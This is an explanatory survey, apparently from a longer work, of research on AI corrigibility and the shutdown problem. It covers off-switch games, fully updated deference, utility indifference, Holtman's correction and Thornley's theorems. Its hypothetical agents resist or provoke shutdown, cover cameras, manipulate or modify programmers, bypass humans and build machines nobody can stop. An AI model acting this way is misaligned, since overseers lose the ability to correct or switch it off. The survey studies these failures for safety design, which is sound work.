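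These three failures do less damage to the off-switch theorem than to Good's. In the game, the decision of the human, Alice, takes effect automatically. If she is always right, deferring is at least as good as acting or shutting down for every possible U. An agent that is risk-sensitive or has imprecise beliefs can see this too, and one that doubts its own updating need not update, because Alice makes the decision. The failures matter if Rob treats her answer as advice that he may ignore, or if the answer may be wrong. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the problem depends on how we interpret deferring. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, think that Good's theorem may be false and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, which is what an agent does when it defers to a human who is always right.

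### When "yes" can arrive as "no"

Rob may not defer if Alice's answers can be misleading, even if he satisfies all of Good's conditions. The line might be noisy, or Alice might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth returns to the case in which Rob considers every utility between −10 and 90 equally likely, so booking is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5.

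Suppose now that each answer is wrong with probability e. There is a 90% chance that the hotel is good for her, with an average value of 45, and a wrong "no" loses this. There is a 10% chance that it is bad for her, with an average value of −5, and a wrong "yes" brings this about. Deferring is therefore worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

This is less than 40 if e is above about 1.2%. The same calculation for other beliefs shows how quickly Rob's tolerance shrinks as he becomes more confident:

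| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Defer | Deferring is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01e | about 0.01% |

However small Alice's error rate, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough. The type of error matters too. If Alice errs mostly when little is at stake, as the noisily rational human does, then with the belief in the middle row, Rob should still ask her unless she answers wrongly more than about 8% of the time.

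Rob never loses by hearing Alice's answer, as long as he can ignore it. If 2% of her answers are wrong, deferring to her is worth about 39.7, whereas listening and then choosing is worth 40, because he books regardless of her answer. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to one way of updating on uncertain evidence, so noise alone need not make information harmful. But a machine that always does what it had planned, whatever its user says, is no easier to control than one that never asks.

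One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer. Neth accepts this if Rob has a reasonable prior, but the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get the details right. Once answers can mislead, whether Rob lets people switch it off depends on its prior, and the correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as the correct reward function.

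Neth also applies this to Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is fairly confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers, he may go ahead without asking, and a single failure of this kind could be irreversible. But the example also needs Rob to underestimate the harm. In the table, he books without asking because he believes that an unwanted hotel does Alice little harm. If he put the average harm in the bad cases at 500 instead of 5, booking at once would be worth −9.5, and he would ask her unless about 45% of her answers were wrong. Similarly, a robot that understood how much people would mind an orange sky would usually ask. The example is therefore partly another case of a wrong model of human preferences.

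Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove AI beneficial faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not apply to real systems, while little can be proved from weaker assumptions that apply more widely. Neth thinks there may be assumptions in between that avoid the dilemma but sees no clear sign of them yet.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

So far, any error has been in the robot's beliefs or in the human's answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot and a human who make no mistakes at all but have different information. Russell is one of the co-authors. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written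 for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

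The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code gives a payoff of 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, she refuses if she has version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and agrees if she has version 2.0, for a payoff of 5. The average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of strategies, and in it the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human whenever it sees legacy code.

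Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant has observed, in that there is an optimal arrangement in which the assistant always defers. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it never defers. The off-switch game fits the first case, since the human knows her own preferences and the robot has no private information. But worries about shutdown mostly concern powerful machines, which may well know a great deal that people do not.

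Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, there are three versions of the operating system:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. She agrees only when she sees a 2, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, always asking would give 7/6, but running code A at once and asking only about code B gives 8/6. With code B, she can now refuse in the one case that would crash her computer and agree in the other two. This works only if she knows the code is B, which she can infer from being asked only if the assistant never asks about code A.

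An obvious remedy is to let the assistant say what it knows. In the first example, if it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2 with the assistant always asking. This works whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, but it may backfire when the assistant can send only a limited number of messages. For any such limit, Garber and colleagues can construct a game in which allowing one more message changes an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

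These examples show that such cases are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether they are common in the real world. The examples also assume a single round and no penalty for asking questions. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be undesirable even when it gives her a higher payoff on average, because the payoff function may represent only what she acts to maximise and not everything she cares about.

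One response is to stop relying on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game and gives the assistant a small set of utilities meant to guarantee corrigibility. They include a penalty that depends on whether the off switch still works, that is, whether the assistant ends up off if it waits and the human orders it off.

### Uncertainty that runs out

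A machine that knows everything its user knows never needs to defer to her, and a machine that keeps learning about her preferences gets closer to that state. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that uncertainty about human values therefore cannot make an AI system accept shutdown. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes a short debate about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and an assistance game is a game in which a machine tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing exactly what that payoff is.

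In the post's example, a machine has three equally likely theories: humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine rules out blue. If it scores 1 for giving humans exactly what they want according to the true theory, its options look like this:

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
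| Make only red paperclips, or only staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Accept shutdown and let humans pursue what they want | c |
| Refuse shutdown, find out which theory is true, then act on it | 1 |

The score c depends on how well the humans' own efforts match the machine's idea of their values. If the last option is not available, the machine accepts shutdown whenever c is above 0.5. With a thousand equally likely theories, c would need to be only slightly above 0.001. This is why one might expect even a machine with an inaccurate idea of human values to defer. But the last option is the best one if the loss from learning is small enough and c is below 1. The machine asks the humans for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips against their wishes.

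Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a robot with other sources of information might take this last option. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the machine can get information and how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

Russell replied that a machine that might still learn something would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring once it expects no further evidence that would settle its remaining uncertainty, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that the machine can foresee this and will protect itself now so that it is still running when that happens.

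Russell also argued that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action like any other in the off-switch game. The machine would propose it and let the human refuse, unless it was already certain of her decision and so indifferent between asking and going ahead. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no reason to object to it. His argument is correct within the game, where the human is the only source of information and her refusal proves that the action is bad for her. It doesn't cover a machine that interprets her refusal through a wrong model, such as Carey's faulty robot, which treated a human's order to stop as a slip.

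Russell objected mainly that the example gives the machine absurd beliefs. A machine could become certain that people want a universe of paperclips only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would move towards the truth. Even if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that would give people 99.9% of the achievable benefit when maximised, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky replied that, for any rule anyone currently knows how to state, the average of the machine's final beliefs would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

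The post concludes that the two sides disagree about whether a machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human preferences. If it could not, its refusal to shut down would be like the autonomous car's refusal to obey the toddler, because it would know better than its user what was good for her. If it could, the learning process meant to make it safe would also remove its only reason to accept correction. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky proved how wrong a realistic prior would be, and the theorems cannot show this because they assume the prior is right.

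It is also unclear how to give a modern system this kind of uncertainty. According to the post, neural network training has no natural place for a probability distribution over human utility functions. Russell answered that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods, as AlphaZero already combines it with search. Yudkowsky agreed that engineers can train systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments that the programmers fully understand, but said that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue real paperclips instead of, say, certain webcam images.

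Russell and Yudkowsky agreed that learning human values is easier than writing them down. Russell compared learning them to giving someone a proven method for finding square roots instead of asking them to guess one. Yudkowsky accepted that this was progress towards a machine that wants the right things, but not towards one that lets people fix it if it wants the wrong things.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on a website that explains alignment ideas, proposes instead that the machine should allow for the possibility that its whole formula for how its goals depend on its programmers is wrong. If the machine treated this as one more uncertainty to average over, it could resolve it by learning and go back to ignoring its programmers. In Carey's game, such a robot would take the shutdown order as a sign that its code was wrong, even though both possibilities in that code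 imply that the human made a mistake. The entry concedes that this sense of being wrong is hard to formalise.

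## Can an agent be made indifferent to its own shutdown button?

The off-switch game gives a machine a reason to accept shutdown, but that reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident in its own judgment. Utility indifference instead uses a correcting term to remove the machine's reason to resist, even if its goal is wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that the correction does this in a simple model, but also shows that the resulting agent still does things nobody would want.

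### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues, who included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
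- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers, so they rejected adding a penalty to its utility function for each forbidden behaviour. If an agent still benefits from misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

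To study the question in miniature, they posed the shutdown problem. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function N, which is a first attempt at stating their goals and may be flawed. They also have a shutdown utility function S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine N and S into one function U that meets five conditions:

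1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises N.

### Why joining the two goals goes wrong

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose S gives c points for shutting down and fewer for carrying on, so the agent always shuts down after a press. The problem is the agent's first action.

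The programmers of a hypothetical bricklaying robot watch it through a camera. The robot can work normally, cover the camera so that they notice fewer problems, or drop bricks to alarm them. Covering the camera and dropping bricks each reduce its normal utility by one point.

| First action | Chance of a press | N without a press | Expected U, c = 0 | Expected U, c = 10 | Expected U, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
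| Work normally | 40% | 10 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Cover the camera | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Drop bricks | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth nothing, the robot covers the camera. If it is worth 20, the robot drops bricks. The robot works normally only when c, the value of shutdown, is between 7 and 10.2. If each manipulation cost 0.01 instead of 1, that range would shrink to between 9.97 and about 10.002. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if c is low enough, the agent prefers any given costly action that makes a press less likely over the default, and if c is high enough, it prefers any given costly action that makes a press more likely. According to the forum post *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, these results follow directly from expected-utility maximisation and need no unusual assumptions about agents.

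Soares and colleagues considered a high c especially dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm so that its programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes building agents that aim at their own shutdown, calls this problem "not so serious". One advantage it claims is that such an agent will simply push the button if it has access to it, but this doesn't apply to agents that cannot reach the button.

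In the table, c = 10 works because shutdown is then worth as much as normal work. But the programmers would have to know that value in advance, and it changes. If a larger contract doubles the value of the robot's work, then without a press, normal work is worth 20 and work with the camera covered is worth 19. With c still at 10, working normally scores 16 and covering the camera scores 18.1.

### The correcting term

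Soares and colleagues let the agent recalculate the balance for each first action a. The combined function is N without a press and S + f(a) after one, where

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

The first term compensates the agent for the normal utility it could have expected without a press. The second cancels whatever it expects to get from S. In the robot example, the results are:

| First action | f if shutdown is worth 0 | f if shutdown is worth 20 | Expected U in both cases |
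|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Cover the camera | 9 | −11 | 9 |
| Drop bricks | 9 | −11 | 9 |

The robot now works normally whatever number the programmers chose for shutdown. The general proof is short:

1. By the time of a press, the agent has already taken its first action, so f(a) is a constant. Adding a constant to S doesn't change which second action scores highest, so the agent does what S rewards and shuts down. This also keeps the definition from being circular, since S alone determines what the agent does after a press.
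2. Without a press, the expected value of U is E[N | no press; a].
3. After a press, it is E[S | press; a] + f(a), which is also E[N | no press; a].
4. The two cases have the same expected value, so their average has that value too, whatever the chance of a press.

Before the press, then, the agent chooses exactly as an N-maximiser would if it were sure nobody would press the button. It won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. The proof assumes that after every first action a press is possible but not certain, since otherwise one of the two averages is undefined.

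The effect of the compensation depends on how engineers calculate it. In one of Carey's games, the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system expects when it reaches the point where humans can press the button. The system then has no reason to resist at that point, but it may still have a reason to take a route that avoids reaching it.

### No reason to keep the button working

The correction also removes any reason for the robot to care about what happens after the button is pressed. Suppose the robot is about to write control software for a crane, and S gives a runaway crane a very low score. Software that obeys stop commands would take slightly longer to write than software that ignores them, which would lower normal utility by 0.01 points. The correction cancels the penalty from S, so the robot writes the software that ignores stop commands.

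| | Crane ignores the stop command | Crane obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| N without a press | 10 | 9.99 |
| S after a press | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correcting term f | 1,000,010 | 9.99 |
| U after a press | 10 | 9.99 |

The robot chooses the crane that nobody can stop. Its compensation grows by exactly as much as S falls, so no penalty in S can affect the choice. Soares and colleagues prove this for any pair of actions: the agent takes the one that scores higher under N, even if the advantage is slight and the action severely damages its ability to shut down. The same reasoning applies when it rewrites its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires that the AI want to preserve the switch and its behaviour even if it can modify itself, but the construction doesn't make the AI want this.

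Two of the five conditions are in tension. An agent that acts exactly like an N-maximiser before the button is pressed can't also sacrifice some of N to preserve its shutdown behaviour, unless N already assigns value to that behaviour. Soares and colleagues didn't know how much an agent should be willing to sacrifice. It shouldn't be willing to sacrifice everything, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

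### Managing the news

An agent that reasons as if nobody will press the button may even arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose the agent will see the result of a coin toss at the same moment as it sees whether anyone has pressed the button. N gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

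The arm doesn't make heads more likely. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down, but the correcting term credits it with the value of heads. Likewise, if the arm presses the button after every loss, a bet that pays 1,000 with a chance of one in a million, and otherwise nothing, counts as 1,000, so the agent would choose it over a certain 10.

The agent may also have an incentive to prevent a press. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button when a coin lands heads, the absence of a press means tails, so the agent gains by removing the arm. Soares and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which the programmers would shut the agent down on hearing something that N, perhaps wrongly, rates as very good news. The agent then has an incentive to modify the programmers. An agent that can't reach its button could also commit itself to causing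 destruction whenever things go badly, so that the programmers press the button.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns actions that lower E[N | no press], and building the arm raises it. Earlier in the paper, Soares and colleagues had formally described manipulation as accepting a loss of N to change the chance of a press, but warned that this description was neither necessary nor sufficient. The failure is therefore an error in a definition, which they found themselves.

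"Corrigibility" suggests that the coin problem might be fixable. The agent reasons that if nobody presses the button, the coin must have landed heads. It could instead ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button and the coin landed as it was going to anyway. The paper leaves that for later work and suggests that the agent's missing motive to preserve shutdown would probably be harder to repair. It also suggests that no simple combination of N and S would work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Elliott Thornley later proved theorems about how widely the difficulty extends.

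### Armstrong's versions

The idea began with Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI with unknown motives and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it if it turned against humanity. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably leave them alone, because skipping that step would make its plan simpler and less likely to fail. It might still turn against humanity, but the explosives would work if it did.

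Armstrong ties the explosion to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. Let E₁ and E₀ be the sets of possible worlds that share one history up to X and in which X does or doesn't have the outcome that sets off the explosives. In every world w in E₁, the AI's utility u becomes

v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U(E) is the average utility of the worlds in E. This has the same form as the 2015 correction, and Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X don't depend on the probability of the explosion.

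The coin trick fails here if the coin lands before X, because Armstrong corrects separately for each history. Once the coin has landed tails, the compensation is the low value of tails. The proof also assumes that the chance of X is fixed. Armstrong warned that the calculation would divide zero by zero if the AI worked out in advance that one outcome was impossible. An arm that always presses the button after tails would create that situation. People who watch a machine and decide whether to stop it behave much more like this arm than like a quantum measurement.

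Soares and colleagues report that a later version by Armstrong avoids their crane problem but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats this kind of behaviour as a tool, called effective disbelief. If an agent's reward is constant whenever some event happens, the agent acts as if the event were impossible and would bet against it at any odds. The proof requires the event to be "unriggable", meaning that the agent can't change its probability, so it doesn't cover a button press that the agent can influence.

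The running example is a robot at a concert. It is supposed to give wristbands to customers who look 18 or over, and it later earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Humans check 1% of customers and penalise the robot for mistakes. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly by appearance.

One remedy makes the reward for selling a drink depend on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't change what would have happened in that case. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method doesn't help if people want an event to give them control over the agent in the actual world rather than an imagined one.

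Another remedy treats wristbands and drinks as separate tasks with rewards R and R′, and pays the robot a corrective reward as it moves from one to the other:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the highest wristband reward the robot could still expect, and V(R′) is the reward it expects from selling drinks. With the correction, the robot hands out wristbands as if it would never sell a drink, then sells drinks as well as it can. As in the 2015 construction, it has no incentive to protect the correction, because deleting C would not change its expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), so that deleting C would lower the robot's expected reward. This also gives it a slight incentive to sell drinks while it is still handing out wristbands, although they think it would probably behave as before.

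### Learners that ignore interruptions

All these agents plan using a known model of the world. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies what happens when an agent learns from experience that people interrupt it. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

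Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of as an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Both of the standard algorithms they examined keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state:

- Q-learning updates the estimate using the best action available in the next state. Once outside, the best action is to carry a box, so the estimate for going out stays near 1 however often humans interfere.
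- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, even if a human forced it. Its estimate falls towards 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the agent acts optimally on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not, but it becomes so if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* roughly summarises the approach as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. This plays the same role for a learning agent as the correcting term.

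The guarantee applies only in the limit. It also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. The proofs therefore allow the agent to ignore some presses, although real operators would want the button to work the first time. In one permitted schedule, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log t. With natural logarithms, that is about 86% at step 1,000 and 93% at step 1,000,000.

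Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a button because the normal goal might be wrong. Since the trained learner acts as if no interruption will come, it has no more reason than the indifferent agent to keep the button working. Newspapers nevertheless misread the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every learning algorithm could be adapted in this way. They explicitly left open the case of policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient training behind Turner's argument about reward.

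### Holtman's agent

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, blames part of the 2015 failure on the formal setup. Soares and colleagues define the utility function U outside the agent's world, so nothing that happens in that world can damage it and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman makes the reward function part of the state of the world, where the agent or anything else can change it. Holtman's agent judges the future by its present reward function while predicting how it would act with an altered one.

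In his simulations, an agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 before people press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The factory makes ten cars per step, and the agent can give up one of them to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies to delay the press in every simulation where lobbying has an effect.

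Holtman's correction is added once to the agent's reward, when the button is pressed. It equals the value of continuing from that exact state with the normal reward function, minus the value of continuing with the shutdown reward function. If the factory ran forever with a discount factor of 0.9, petrol production would be worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 and electric production 100, so the correction would be 100. The agent then gets 200 whether or not people press the button, and in the simulations it stops lobbying.

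Unlike the 2015 term, this one doesn't depend on what the agent would infer from the button not being pressed. Holtman shows the difference with a gamble that yields 20 cars or none, where an arm presses the button after a loss. His version of the 2015 agent gambles even when its chance of winning is 30%. The new agent gambles only when its chance is at least 50%, as it would without the arm.

The new agent also protects its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it could alter the shutdown part of its reward function so that, after a press, it went on making petrol cars. That future is worth −200 under its present reward function. The correction still adds 200 and subtracts only the 100 that an unaltered agent would earn, so the total is −200 + 200 − 100 = −100, compared with 200 if the agent makes no change. This fixes the flaw in the crane example, where the compensation grew with the damage.

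This works only for the reward function, however. If something is going to break the electric-car line, the shutdown reward available to an unaltered agent also falls and the compensation rises to match, so Holtman's agent won't give up even one petrol car to save the line. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent pursuing the shutdown goal could not achieve a minimum amount. The agent then saves the line, and if it builds a second petrol line, it builds one it can stop.

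Even so, the penalty doesn't cover a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they can stop, since their own plans may change, but his argument for this is informal. He also relies on engineers to ensure that pressing or disabling the button uses up resources. His agent would disable the button if doing so increased car production by 1%. He states that the agent meets all five of the 2015 conditions, plus one of his own about keeping the equipment needed for shutdown. He proves that it shuts down after a press and pursues the normal goal before one, but the rest depends partly on these further arguments. He also reports that he later found a case where an agent that meets all six conditions still lobbies for other reasons.

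Holtman's main proof assumes that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent's computer contains. When he dropped this assumption, he found what he calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a device that would detect an agent running purely on the shutdown reward and slow that agent's electric-car production. No such agent ever exists, but the correction subtracts the reward it would have earned, so the device raises the compensation. The agent then lobbies for the button to be pressed earlier to collect that compensation. Holtman designed a second correction that removes this incentive and does not need the assumption.

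### What the target system would have to be like

Every version of indifference except the interruptible learners requires designers to add a term to the agent's utility or reward function and have the agent pursue the result. Armstrong's proposal begins "if we have access to u and the ability to change it". Holtman argues that his correction is widely useful because people expect that engineers could re-implement any advanced agent as a utility maximiser without making it less intelligent. But even if some utility function describes an agent's choices, the agent's code need not contain that function as a separate, editable part. A trained neural network contains parameters, and as Turner argued, the reward function used to train it need not be its goal.

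Designers would also have to write S. Soares and colleagues assume that designers can do this, but call the assumption unrealistic. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for days. Holtman proposes that S should make the agent quickly accept an authorised update to its normal goal, and the update can then contain instructions for stopping safely.

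The agent must also recognise a button press. Soares and colleagues divide the agent's possible observations into those that include a press and those that don't. Holtman assumes that the agent's sensors are accurate, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it knows the true model of the world. But if the bricklaying robot's programmers stop it by cutting the power, and its model doesn't count this as a press, the correction never applies and the robot treats a power cut as worth nothing. Working normally is then worth 6 and covering the camera 8.1, the same values as when the robot had no correcting term and shutdown was worth nothing.

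Holtman suggests a button that is harder to misread. A remote centre regularly sends signed messages that let the agent keep its normal goal. The absence of these messages counts as a press, so cutting the connection also works. The agent could still defeat the system by stealing the signing key, so engineers would have to make that theft very difficult.

In Holtman's model, events in the world can change the agent's reward function but can't damage or tamper with the machinery that plans and chooses. Even the reward function is safe only if nothing in the world is able and willing to change it. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it holds out for about 5,000. But a large penalty could make an agent spend heavily on protection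 against meteorites, or pay anyone who threatens to alter it, even if the threat isn't very credible.

Both of Holtman's proofs assume that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged, and he thinks some version of this assumption is unavoidable. He writes that whether it holds will depend partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

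## Do the impossibility results about shutdown cover every kind of agent?

Soares and colleagues had shown that expected-utility maximisers with a two-part goal will often give something up to influence their shutdown button, but agents built on different principles might not. The theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) apply to any agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions, whether or not it has a utility function. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these conditions. Thornley therefore proposed asking of each condition whether a useful agent could violate it, and whether doing so would help keep the agent from interfering with the button.

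### From preference to interference

In Thornley's terms, a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and a lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. X ≽ Y means that the agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent, written X ~ Y. If neither holds, it has a preferential gap.

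In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It expects a press with probability g if it leaves the button alone, f if it tries to prevent a press and h if it tries to cause one, where f < g < h. Its choice affects nothing else. P is the lottery it gets after a press, when it shuts down at once, and U is the lottery it gets otherwise. The theorem has six conditions:

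| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of X and Y doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Better Chances | If p > q, then X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If X ~ Y, moving probability from X to Y makes no difference to the agent |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and values its present actions accordingly |
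| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button |

The theorem is that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause one. For an agent that prefers U, the proof runs as follows:

1. Whichever action the agent takes, the same things follow a press, except that the trajectory records a different action. The agent is indifferent to that difference, so one P can stand for all three cases, and likewise one U.
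2. By Backward Induction, the agent treats preventing as fP + (1 − f)U, leaving as gP + (1 − g)U and causing as hP + (1 − h)U.
3. Since f is the smallest of the three probabilities, preventing gives U the best chance. By Better Chances and Transitivity, the agent prefers it to both alternatives.
4. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one, so it tries to prevent the press.

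For example, if f, g and h are 10%, 40% and 90%, the agent compares a 90% chance of U with chances of 60% and 10%.

An agent could escape this result by not caring whether anyone presses the button. The Second Theorem shows that this is rarely possible if the agent also satisfies Completeness, which requires X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for any two lotteries X and Y and so rules out preferential gaps. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, and by Transitivity it ranks anything better than X above Y.

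Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, with zero to five facts, and it prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a long one with three to that short one. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long one, so at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. A useful agent need not have exactly these preferences, but it needs many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and these lead to many preferences about shutdown.

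The Third Theorem concerns the price an agent will pay. Write ⟨50, shutdown⟩ for discovering 50 facts and then being shut down. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that a last step with no facts is worth nothing to it. Then

⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩

so it would give up 50 facts now to avoid shutdown at the next step. In general, suppose an agent is patient enough to prefer ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. By Completeness, it ranks ⟨i, j⟩ against ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If it likes continuing at least as much, it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it accepts a loss of e to stay on. If it prefers shutdown, it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it accepts a loss of e to be shut down. More patient agents accept larger losses. Engineers could train impatient agents, but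 impatience also makes agents less useful.

### Is an aversion to tampering enough?

The most natural condition to violate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which could be done by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in such an aversion. An agent trained not to block the button could still make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent to block it. Training against each method might make the agent dislike those particular methods without making it dislike interference in general. The aversion might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity in deployment.

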